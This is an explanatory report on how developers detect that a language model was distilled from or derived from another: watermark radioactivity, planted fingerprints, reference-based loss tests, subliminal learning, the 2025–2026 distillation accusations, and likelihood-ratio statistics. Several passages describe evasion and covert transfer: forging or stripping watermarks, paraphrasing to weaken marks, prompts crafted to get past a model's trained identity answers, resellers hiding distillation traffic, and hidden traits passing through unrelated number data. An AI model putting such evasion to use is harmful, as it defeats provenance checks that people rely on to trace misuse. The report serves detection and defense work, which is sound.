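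### How a watermark passes to a student

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a slight preference for the same green tokens. This effect, which they call radioactivity, lets a developer look for its own watermark in another company's model.

The inherited preference is much weaker than the original. Suppose 27% of a student's tokens are green instead of the expected 25%. That surplus of two percentage points is 7.5 times smaller than the 15 points in the earlier example. The number of tokens required for a given z grows with the square of this ratio, so reaching a z of 4.9 takes 200 × 7.5², or about 11,000 tokens. If the student's green share were 25.5%, the test would take 180,000 tokens.

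Sander and colleagues had a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens. Their watermark used γ = 0.25, δ = 3 and a window of two tokens. They then fine-tuned a Llama 1 model of the same size on six data mixtures, with between 0% and 100% of the examples watermarked.

They tested these students under four conditions. In the two open conditions, the teacher's owner could run text through the student and read its prediction at every position. In the two closed conditions, the owner saw only the student's replies. In one condition of each pair, the owner had a record of the answers the student's developer had collected, and in the other, the owner had to use fresh watermarked text of the same kind. The table gives the p-values and the share of the student's fine-tuning data that carried the watermark.

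| Owner's records | Open student | Closed student |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the collected answers | Below 10⁻³⁰ at 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ at 1% |
| No record of them | Below 10⁻⁵ at 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ at 10% |

A company that suspects a rival will often be in the bottom-right position, since the rival may have used accounts that nobody can link to it. That test scored 600,000 tokens, selected from about 1.5 million tokens of replies. The full set of replies would cost about $23 at GPT-5.4's output price.

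The p-values are valid only if the test counts tokens carefully. The prompts contain watermarked text, so a model that repeats phrases from them will output green tokens even if it learned nothing from the teacher. Sander and colleagues therefore counted each combination of tokens once and ignored any whose window appeared in the prompt. Without these precautions, students not trained on watermarked text had an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ in the closed test. With them, the average was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

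Some watermarks are unsuitable for this test even if the owner counts carefully. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) reports that a scheme called WaterMax gave a p-value of 10⁻⁶ for a model that had not been trained on the watermarked text, compared with 0.93 for an ordinary green list. WaterMax generates several versions of a passage and keeps the one that scores highest. This favors passages in which the most natural next word is green, and any competent model will predict such words.

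The experiment also concerns fine-tuning, where 14 million tokens is a lot of data. In a pretraining run of 30 trillion tokens, the same text would be less than one part in two million. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) lists the share of watermarked text among the factors that determine how easily a tester can detect it, along with the model's size and the fine-tuning method.

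### Whether the inherited mark lasts

Further training weakens the inherited preference but doesn't necessarily erase it. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student on data that was 10% watermarked, then fine-tuned it again on human-written text. The p-value in the open test rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence.

Rewording the teacher's answers before training weakens the watermark more, because the teacher did not choose many of the words the student then learns from. Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier research that text watermarks largely survive light edits, but that paraphrasing and translation substantially reduce detection. Detection also depends on the language of the test. A student trained on English text had a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ when tested in English, but between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² in four other languages.

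Window length makes an especially large difference. With 30,000 scored tokens from a closed student trained entirely on watermarked text, typical p-values were about 10⁻⁴⁴ for a window of one token, 10⁻¹⁰ for two and 0.04 for four. Any given run of four tokens appears too rarely in the training text for a student to learn which word should follow it. Anthropic describes Claude's watermark as depending on "a few words that come before", so students may inherit it only faintly. Outsiders can't check this because the exact settings are secret.

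Even a watermark that leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged can sometimes pass to a student. In Sander and colleagues' experiments, Aaronson's scheme passed to students at least as readily as the green list. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) found no such transfer in models that control robots. After a student learned from the watermarked actions, the AUC for detecting the mark was 0.504 with one model and 0.508 with another, no better than guessing. A different mark, which added the same small bias whenever the robot was in a given state, had an AUC between 0.74 and 0.87. Repetition probably explains the difference. Aaronson's scheme favors the same choices every time the same window occurs, so a student sees the pattern repeatedly, while the robot watermark left no persistent pattern to imitate.

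Several recent methods make the mark easier for students to learn. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) selects tokens according to how a student is likely to change when it trains on them. In tests on mathematics, dialogue and code, this method balanced text quality and detection better than earlier watermarks did.

Watermarking may not harm the student enough for the distiller to notice. In *TextSeal* (2026), distillation raised students' scores on a school mathematics test by 10 to 15 points, and watermarking the teacher's worked solutions made no significant difference. *Watermark Basins* (2026) repeated the comparison with the same watermark, training 100 students with different keys for each watermark setting, and their average scores matched those of a student trained on unmarked solutions. Sander and colleagues also found no significant effect overall. Their fully watermarked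 student scored three points lower than the unmarked one on a programming test, but the test has only 164 problems, so the difference is about five answers.

A mark can even pass to a student model that never sees the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only scored the student's answers, but the student picked up a detectable pattern in both the form of its answers and how it solved problems. The pattern remained detectable after continued training, although targeted attempts to remove it weakened it further.

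*Asking Back* (2026) marks the teacher's behavior instead of its word choice, using hidden instructions to give a Llama model particular conversational habits. The researchers used base models as students because a model already trained as an assistant might have similar habits of its own. In a real investigation, an assistant could likewise have acquired a habit without any contact with the teacher, so the teacher's owner would still have to estimate the false positive rate from other models.

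### Planted fingerprints

A watermark helps show that somebody trained on a model's outputs. If somebody has taken the weights, the developer can look for a planted fingerprint instead. To plant one, the developer trains the model before release to give a fixed reply to each of a set of secret prompts. If a suspect service gives the same replies, it probably runs that model or one derived from it. A student model trained only on the original's ordinary answers would normally lack the fingerprint, because it never saw the secret prompts.

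The replies have to be unusual, since an unrelated model might produce an obvious one. But a bizarre reply is harder to train into the model without side effects and easier for others to spot. Nasery and colleagues, in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), look for replies between these extremes. They generate a secret prompt and rank the possible next tokens by the probability the model gives them. They exclude the most likely tokens, which together make up a chosen share of the probability, and pick the reply at random from the k tokens just below that cut-off. This produces a plausible reply that the model would otherwise seldom give.

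Because the developer chooses among the k tokens at random, we can calculate a false positive rate. An innocent model's reply cannot depend on which token the developer drew, so it matches with a probability of at most 1/k. With k = 10 and 20 independently drawn fingerprints, an innocent model has about a 7 in a million chance of matching at least half of them. The test can therefore succeed even if later training has erased up to half of the fingerprints.

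Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 fingerprints in one Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods could add, without degrading its performance. The fingerprints persisted after fine-tuning on standard data. Having many fingerprints helps because each test reveals some of the secret prompts to the operator of the suspect service, who could then block them. An owner with thousands in reserve can keep testing. The result comes from one fairly small model and ordinary fine-tuning, so it is weaker evidence that fingerprints would survive years of reuse or deliberate attempts to remove them.

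### Forged marks and false claims

The person who holds the key can also cheat. In the earlier example, an unmarked text had a one in 450,000 chance of containing at least 80 green tokens. A dishonest claimant who tried a million keys on that text would expect about two to give at least 80, and could claim that one of those was the original key. With fingerprints, the claimant could collect a suspect model's odd replies and pretend to have planted them.

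The remedy is for the developer to commit to the secret before releasing the model. It can deposit the key or the list of fingerprints with a third party, or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the secret. The calculated false positive rate then applies, provided that the developer also reports every test it ran. If a thief trained a second set of fingerprints into a stolen model and claimed to own it, the stolen copy would contain both sets, while the original release would contain only the owner's.

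Outsiders can forge a watermark too. *WaterJudge* notes that scoring a text with a simple green-list scheme requires only the tokenizer and the function that produces the lists. Anyone who has both can also write green text, so the function has to stay secret. Even then, an attacker could collect a lot of watermarked text and train a model to imitate the pattern, as a student model does by accident. A watermark that students learn easily is therefore likely to be easier to forge. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) includes how hard a mark is to learn and forge among its criteria for comparing methods.

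A genuine watermark can also enter a developer's training data by accident. Sander and colleagues mention paid annotators who used ChatGPT to do their work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that press officers who have Claude tidy up or translate a press release could leave an AI signature in it. A developer who collects such documents from the web trains on Claude's word choices without using Claude. A positive radioactivity test is therefore evidence that a model trained on watermarked text, but not that its developer meant to copy the teacher.

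Few people can check a company's claim about its own watermark. Anthropic limits its detector to eligible organizations such as regulators, researchers and the media, and OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organizations. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a watermark, which is inconvenient for testing a student model. If a green-list detector has a false positive rate of 1% and 27% of the student's tokens are green, it would flag about 50 of every thousand 200-token replies from the student, instead of 10. That would be clear evidence if the 1% were exact, but Nemecek and colleagues found that no company had published its detector's calibration. An outsider would have to measure the false positive rate on unrelated models, and would lose the main advantage of a planted mark.

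Nemecek and colleagues also point out that a company could give each customer a different watermark key and identify the source of a text by finding the key that matches. This would help the company discover which account had supplied a rival's training data, but it would also let the company trace ordinary users. Anthropic states that its watermark carries no identifying information, but outsiders cannot check this.

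### Text that carries no mark

None of these tests works on a model whose developer planted nothing, and much of the text usable for distillation is unmarked. Anthropic began watermarking only in August 2026, so answers that a rival collected from Claude before then have no watermark. Rijo reports that OpenAI's watermark is on by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU. API customers must turn it on themselves, and a customer who plans to train a competing model has no reason to do so.

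Anyone who downloads an open model's weights also controls the program that picks the tokens, and can run it without a watermark. *MarkTune* (2025) trains the watermark into the weights instead. A student model with the same architecture inherited much of the watermark when it learned from the teacher's full probabilities, but the researchers didn't test smaller students, which are more typical of distillation.

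Without a watermark, Sander and colleagues could detect training on a teacher's outputs only by membership inference, which required a record of those outputs and open access to the student model.

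## Detecting that a model was trained on another model's outputs

If the teacher's text has no watermark, an investigator has to look for traces that the student picked up by accident. These are usually fainter than the traces left when one model is built from another's weights, because a distilled student learns only from the teacher's text.

A developer may train on anything from a thousand answers to billions of tokens, from one teacher model or several, and may have another model reword the answers first. A developer can also use the teacher only to grade the student's attempts, so the student is never trained on the teacher's writing. As with watermarked text, a developer can pick up another model's outputs from the web by accident, so evidence that a model learned from them is not by itself evidence of deliberate distillation.

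### Models that give another model's name

When a model gives its name as ChatGPT or Claude, users often conclude that its developer copied the named model. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to score models on this behavior. They started with 50 prompts designed to get past a model's trained answers about itself, and used an automated tool to repeatedly reword the ones that worked. The strict score is the share of attempts in which the model claimed to be another known system. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max both scored 25%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave almost no suspicious replies.

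The researchers also compared base models with their instruct versions, which developers fine-tune to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 28.8% | 8.2% |

Developers make an instruct model by training a base model further, so the instruct model has been trained on everything the base model was. Lee and colleagues concluded that base models are more heavily distilled, but more probably, fine-tuning trained the Qwen models to give their proper name and left the rest of what they had learned in place. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model was not distilled.

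A high score is ambiguous too, because a model could have learned the false name from ChatGPT conversations on the web. The researchers checked samples by hand for four models and agreed with at least 96% of the strict positive verdicts, but this confirms only that the models gave a false name.

The method also fails if the teacher's answers contain nothing about which model wrote them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Leave It to the Experts*, trained pairs of small models on coding, mathematics, science and puzzles. One model in each pair learned from DeepSeek-R1. Asking the models about their identity did not reveal the distilled model in any of the nine pairs.

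### Similar wording, grammar and mistakes

Lee and colleagues also had a model rate how closely other models' answers resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, on a scale from 1 to 5. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63. To check the scale, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data. Its score on one set of questions rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three.

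This shows that distillation can raise the score, but other things can too. Developers train models to please similar users and solve similar problems, and right answers to a mathematics question tend to look alike. The two measures can also disagree. Llama's instruct version resembled GPT-4o less than any other model tested, yet its base version gave false names more often than any Qwen base model.

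*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) tested an easier task, identifying which of five known open models each student had learned from. The students were copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, trained to write summaries, answer questions or follow instructions. Comparing the student's text with each candidate's text for similarity was barely better than chance, with an average AUC of about 0.52. Choosing the candidate that best predicted the student's text was also unreliable. In one case, Google's Gemma model predicted its own student's summaries much less accurately than other students' summaries.

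Grammar was more informative. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old red house" became determiner, adjective, adjective, noun, and found the 50 most common four-word patterns. They trained a simple classifier to recognize the teachers by these patterns, then applied it to the students' text. Its accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.71 across seven datasets, compared with 0.2 for guessing. Students evidently copy some of their teacher's sentence structure. However, the classifier always picks one of the five candidate teachers, even if the student learned from none of them.

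Shared mistakes about obscure facts are better evidence, but two models may have learned the same wrong founding date for a museum from the same inaccurate web page. The mistakes that Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shares with other companies' models don't show whether Baidu requested answers from those models or collected their answers from the web. The absence of shared mistakes shows little, since a model distilled only from a teacher model's coding answers won't learn the teacher's mistakes about museums.

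### Comparing the student with an earlier version

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, get much better results by measuring what changed between two versions of a model. They collect answers from each candidate teacher and compute

score = earlier version's loss on the answers − suspect's loss on the answers

Suppose the earlier version has a loss of 1.20 on teacher A's answers and 0.80 on teacher B's, and the suspect has losses of 0.95 and 0.75. The suspect's loss is still lower on B's answers, but it fell by 0.25 on A's and only 0.05 on B's, so A is more likely to be the teacher. Like reference-based membership inference, comparing the drops in loss corrects for text that is easy for any model to predict.

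The researchers distilled three teachers into four small models, using about 1,000 answers each time, and kept the 19 students that improved. Given four candidates, the method identified the right teacher for all 19. For two of the teachers, the suspect's loss without the correction did not identify the right teacher for any student. In one series of tests, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. The method also identified DeepSeek-R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of all seven public models known to have been trained on its outputs.

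Deciding whether any of the candidates was a model's teacher is harder. To conclude that one was, Rawat and colleagues required the leading candidate to beat the runner-up by more than a threshold on two separate sets of questions. They set the threshold using other models, and counted false alarms by removing the true teacher from the list of candidates.

| Models tested | Distilled models detected | False alarms with the true teacher removed |
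|---|---|---|
| New students, familiar teachers | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| New teachers | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Public students of DeepSeek-R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Most of the misses were students of Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers. The second row matters most for an accusation involving a closed model, because an outsider is unlikely to have confirmed students of that teacher to set the threshold with.

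The test also requires the probabilities that the suspect and its earlier version assign to text they did not generate, so in practice both must usually be open models. It also depends on the teacher's written reasoning. When the researchers used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, they did not identify it as the teacher of any of the seven public models. Many closed models show users only a summary of their reasoning, or none of it.

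Rawat and colleagues then tried the method on models with disputed histories. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, compared with its preview version, had moved most clearly toward DeepSeek-R1, which fits the timing because DeepSeek released R1 between the two versions. For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, the leading candidates were DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview, but the only earlier OpenAI model available for the main comparison was GPT-2 XL, which is far too different to be a good reference. The researchers call these results preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the work.

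They also noticed that o1 and its successor o3 use unusual typographic characters more often than other models. They replaced these characters in o1's answers with plain codes and measured how much worse the suspect predicted the rewritten answers than the originals, again relative to an earlier model. The gap was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students of o1, and at most 0.037 for nine models with no expected connection to o1.

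For DeepSeek-R1 the gap was 0.937, about 13 times the largest gap among the known students. Distillation may not explain a gap this large, since direct training on o1's answers produced nothing close to it in the experiment. The reference model for R1 was an older DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters, and if that model handles unusual characters badly, the gap would be large even without distillation.

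### Training the missing controls

Ideally, someone testing whether a model was trained on another model's outputs would know how it would behave without that training. Chen and Du (2026) created such untrained versions for comparison in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*. They fine-tuned 50 copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a Qwen teacher's reasoning, and another 50 on reference answers to the same kinds of questions. Each copy was trained on a random half of 500 questions. They then measured how well every model predicted the teacher's reasoning.

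A single answer distinguished the two groups poorly, with an AUC of 0.67, but adding up the evidence from all 500 answers separated them perfectly. A suspect's p-value uses the same formula as the calibrated extraction test, with innocent copies in place of unseen texts. With 50 copies, it cannot fall below 1/51 (about 0.02). A p-value of 0.001 would require training 999 innocent copies, which is feasible for a small model but not for a frontier one. Rewording the teacher's reasoning before training weakened the signal, but the test still flagged all the students at the 5% level.

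The test assumes that the accuser knows the suspect's training procedure and which questions the suspect was trained on. A company might find the questions in its own usage logs. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) suggests another way to find them. It reports that a distilled model assigns a probability close to 1 to more of the tokens it generates when it answers a question from its distillation data.

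The innocent copies are also an easy comparison, because they learned only from reference answers. A real developer might have trained on reasoning from its own models or a third company's, and the experiment doesn't show that the test would clear that developer.

### Evidence from weights and expert routing

If the suspect model's weights are open, an investigator can use them to find inputs that help identify its teacher. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, did this for image models. They used the student's weights to generate artificial images that the student classified confidently, then checked which candidate teacher's outputs on those images were closest to the student's. With 100 images, the method chose the right teacher 87% to 89% of the time among four candidates on one dataset, and 75% to 79% of the time among three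 on another.

The experiment also shows that detection depends on the amount of distillation. Shi and colleagues varied the weight that training gave to the teacher's outputs relative to the correct labels. When the teacher's outputs had less than half the weight, the student could be as close to an unrelated model of the same design as to its own teacher, and the method could fail. The researchers did not test language models.

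Li and colleagues look instead at expert routing, which is how a mixture-of-experts model selects experts for each kind of input. They propose that a student inherits some of the way its teacher processes inputs, as well as the teacher's answers. Since outsiders can't see a closed teacher's experts, they fine-tune a stand-in model on the teacher's answers to 280 prompts and study the stand-in's routing. They then compare this routing with that of two students, only one of which learned from the teacher, and pick the closer match as the one that did.

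The routing method's reported accuracy with access to the students' weights is 94%, averaged over four subjects. It was right for eight of the nine pairs, while an existing classifier based on writing style, which scored 88%, was right for seven. When the routing method had only text from the students, and used stand-ins for them too, it was right for all nine.

In the text-only version, all the experts belong to the stand-ins, so the method compares texts indirectly. It may work well because all the stand-ins have the same design. The test doesn't give a false positive rate, because one student in every pair had been trained on the teacher's outputs and the method only had to pick which one.

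### Subliminal learning

A student model can sometimes inherit a trait from its teacher through text that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts an example in which they instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned only on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too. They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model.

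The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights, or nearly the same. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose both models start with identical parameters, and the teacher's training then changes its parameters by a small amount Δ. On any input x, its output now differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) describes how the output responds to each parameter. One small training step toward the teacher's output changes the student's parameters by

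δ = η × J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ

where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ · δ = η × |J(x)Δ|²

Because a square cannot be negative, the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. Training on numbers can therefore also change what the student says about cats. If the models start from different weights, the same parameter plays a different role in each, so the student's step need not overlap with the teacher's change. Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer between models built on different base models.

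Subliminal learning therefore offers little help when one company accuses another of training on its model's outputs. DeepSeek's models don't start from Claude's weights, so we wouldn't expect them to inherit Claude's hidden traits through unrelated text. Such an inherited trait would be evidence of a shared base model as much as of distillation.

Subliminal learning may also be narrower than it first appeared. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits transfer together early in training and separate only later, so a student's trait may not exactly match its teacher's.

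### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

Public accusations of distillation rely mostly on records of who sent requests to the teacher model. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

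The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026). Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and other signs of shared infrastructure, in some cases with help from other firms. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers.

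All of this comes from usage logs and similar records. Anthropic published no comparison between Claude's outputs and those of the accused companies' models. If its attributions are right, the logs show that the companies collected Claude's answers but don't directly show that they trained on them.

The content of the requests makes training a likely purpose. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful as training data. Others asked it to grade answers for reinforcement learning, which might leave little trace of Claude's style in the student. Anthropic watched MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, Anthropic reports, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

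The totals are less certain than the existence of the campaigns. Anthropic describes resellers that mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests to avoid detection, and outsiders can't check how well Anthropic separated them. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American policy group, calls the counts allegations by the provider. It adds a later accusation that operators linked to Alibaba held 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5.

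In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him saying the government had "information" about this.

The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) followed with a joint advisory on September 8 that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It also lists the US models that each company targeted (Stan, 2026). The advisory's summary describes billions of tokens, shared subscriptions and resellers that hid the users' identities. These are facts about access, of the kind found in providers' records or intelligence reports, and the summary cites no tests of the accused companies' models.

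On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports the accusation but not the evidence for it.

| Date | Accuser | Accused | Evidence described |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | David Sacks | DeepSeek | "Substantial evidence" |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Usage logs and related records |
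| June 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | Counts of accounts and exchanges |
| July 2026 | Michael Kratsios | Moonshot | Government "information" |
| September 8, 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI | Six Chinese companies | Access routes and amounts of data |
| September 30, 2026 | OpenAI | Moonshot | None in Ruberry's report |

Kimi K3 is an open model, so outsiders could supplement the logs by testing its outputs. They could apply Rawat and colleagues' method, with the earlier Kimi K2.5 as the reference, although Claude's hidden reasoning would weaken the test.

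Anthropic could do more because it knows which prompts it received. If it also kept the answers, it could generate nine new answers to each prompt with the same model and settings, then check which of the ten is most predictable to K3. If K3 had never trained on the original answer, that answer should rank first about one time in ten. If the original answers ranked first clearly more often than that over thousands of prompts, the result would link the logs to K3, by the same reasoning that makes canaries work.

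### Replies and doubts

None of the three companies accused in February had responded by the time TechInformed reported the story. After the accusation about Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and had no legal basis. It also called them a double standard, saying that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. Fortune (2026) raised a similar point about Anthropic, comparing the company's complaint with its own $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

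The charge of hypocrisy doesn't bear on whether distillation took place. The ministry's complaint about evidence is partly fair, since the accusers have published conclusions drawn from logs but not the logs. Its argument that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them is less persuasive. Developers can fine-tune on a teacher's answers late in a model's development, and MiniMax reportedly switched to a new Claude model in one day.

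Usage logs can't show how much the Chinese models owe to distillation. The US agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and Anthropic believes their progress depends on it "in significant part". SCSP supports stronger protections against distillation but is more cautious about its effects. It acknowledges real Chinese engineering advances and notes that benchmark scores can't separate them from gains due to distillation.

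The gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch index shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025, according to SCSP. The US agencies say the distillation campaigns had been under way since at least late 2024, so the gap grew during them. It might have grown more without distillation.

The amount of text is also inconclusive. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first accusation contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, or about 0.05% of the tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. But a small amount of good fine-tuning data can have a large effect. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning a small Qwen model on about 1,000 answers from GPT-OSS raised its score on a mathematics test from 39.8% to 53.4%. A frontier model would probably gain less. Five of the study's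 24 student models did not improve enough to be included in the main tests.

A better measure would trace individual steps in the student's reasoning. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares the probability of each step under the distilled model, its teacher and the student before distillation. If a step is much more probable under the teacher than under the original student, the method attributes it to the teacher. For a model such as Kimi K3, outsiders might use an earlier Kimi model as the original student, but only Anthropic can calculate the probabilities under Claude.

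## How strong the evidence is: error rates, base rates and concealment

The probability that an accusation is true after a positive test result depends on both the test's error rates and how likely the accusation was to be true before the test.

Suppose an investigator screens 200 models for descent from one open model, and 4 of them descend from it. The test flags 85% of derived models and 5% of the rest. On average, it flags 3.4 of the 4 derived models and 9.8 of the other 196. Since 3.4 of these 13.2 flags are correct, a flagged model has about a 26% chance of being derived.

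A test can look much better than this on a benchmark that contains many derived models. In one of the two benchmarks for Nikolić and colleagues' provenance test, 383 of 531 models were derived from others. With that mix, about 98% of the flags in the example would be correct. A published precision figure therefore applies only to groups of suspect models with a similar share of true cases.

### The likelihood ratio

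Forensic scientists express the strength of a finding as a likelihood ratio:

LR = probability of the finding if the accusation is true / probability of the finding if it is false

For a flag in the example, this is 0.85 / 0.05 = 17. To combine it with what the investigator already knew, we use odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × LR

The odds before the test were 4 to 196, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 17 gives 17 to 49, which is the 26% found above. If other evidence had already put the probability of descent at 50%, the same flag would raise it to 94%.

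Someone who concludes from a likelihood ratio of 17 that guilt is 17 times as likely as innocence commits the prosecutor's fallacy. In *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator asks experts to warn readers about this fallacy in their reports.

To be 95% confident that a flagged model is derived, the investigator needs odds of 19 to 1. If the prior odds are 1 to 49, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of 19 × 49 = 931. With 85% recall, the false positive rate can be at most 0.85 / 931, or about 0.09%. Perfect recall would raise that limit only to 0.11%, so the investigator gains far more from reducing false positives than from catching more derived models.

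SWGDAM's *Guidelines for Reporting Likelihood Ratios* (2025), from a North American group of DNA experts, give a check called Turing's rule. At most one innocent case in 1,000 should produce a likelihood ratio of 1,000 or more. If innocent cases reached that ratio more often, true cases would have to reach it more than 100% of the time. Anyone who claims such ratios for a model test can therefore run it on thousands of unrelated models and count how many score 1,000 or more.

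The likelihood ratio also depends on which innocent explanation is considered. SWGDAM points out that a DNA result can be compared with what an unrelated stranger would produce, or with what a sibling would. Models trained on the same data are like siblings. Suppose a test flags 85% of derived models, 0.05% of unrelated ones and 40% of those trained on the same data. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 1,700 if the alternative is an unrelated model, but only about 2 if it is a model trained on the same data.

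### Which tests can reach 0.09%

Measuring such a low false positive rate takes many innocent models. If a test flags none of n independent innocent models, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. An investigator would need to test about 3,300 innocent models with no false positives to show that the rate is below 0.09%.

Stemma was tested on only 672 unrelated pairs of models. Even if none had been false positives, the test could not have supported a false positive rate below about 0.4%. The pairs also reuse the same 56 models, so they are not fully independent. At the reported false positive rate of 1%, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 88, which would raise a 2% prior probability that two models are related to 64%.

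Tests can reach much lower error rates if they rely on a random choice the accuser made in advance. Canaries, suitable watermarks and the training-order test of Kuditipudi and colleagues all do this.

| Kind of test | What determines the false positive rate | Can it reach 0.09%? |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries, watermarks and fingerprints with random secrets | The random draw | Yes, with enough secrets or text |
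| Correlation with the training order | The random shuffle | Yes |
| Long verbatim passages | The chance of producing the same text independently | Yes, but only to show training on the text |
| Comparison with retrained innocent copies | The number and realism of the copies | Only with about 1,100 copies |
| Shared wrong answers | Errors on known unrelated models | Not yet demonstrated |
| Similarity to a parent, relative to control models | The choice of controls | No known bound |
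| Low loss on one ordinary document | A model that nobody can retrain | No |

A planted fingerprint does not always belong in the first row. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, train a model to use secret sentence structures in its conclusions when it answers questions on a chosen subject, such as mathematics. The owner then asks a suspect 100 new questions and counts how many conclusions have one of these structures. The threshold is

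threshold = 100 × p₀ + √(50 × ln(1/α))

Here p₀ is the highest rate at which an innocent model should use the structures, and α is the target false positive rate. Sun and colleagues estimated p₀ at 2.95% from three control models. With α at 0.1%, the threshold rounds up to 22, and a suspect must exceed it.

The test detected the fingerprint in all 57 combinations of model and conditions, and flagged none of the unmarked models. But the intended false-positive rate of 0.1% depends on an accurate estimate of p₀. An unmarked model that naturally used these structures in 15% of its conclusions would exceed the threshold about 2% of the time, or 20 times as often as intended. If it used them in 25% of its conclusions, it would exceed the threshold about 70% of the time.

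Even an exact p-value accounts only for matches that arise by chance, not for investigators' mistakes. Suppose investigators test the wrong file or mislabel a model in one case out of 1,000, and each such mistake produces a false match. The likelihood ratio then cannot exceed about 1,000, even if the p-value is 10⁻³⁰. Getting the same result in a second laboratory would therefore strengthen the accusation more than collecting more text.

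### Applying the tests to different models

Researchers can measure error rates only on models whose history they know, and most of these are small and open. The largest model in Stemma's benchmark had 14 billion parameters. The closed models that attract accusations can be a hundred times larger, and their developers may have trained them quite differently.

A test's accuracy can fall sharply even from one group of small open models to another, as the provenance test's did on Stemma's benchmark. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Stemma, ran the provenance test and three other earlier tests on this benchmark. At a false positive rate of 1%, the four tests detected between 7% and 19% of the related pairs, giving likelihood ratios between 7 and 19. The comparison may favour Stemma because its developers chose the benchmark, but LLMmap and the provenance test, two of the four, had done well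 in their own developers' experiments.

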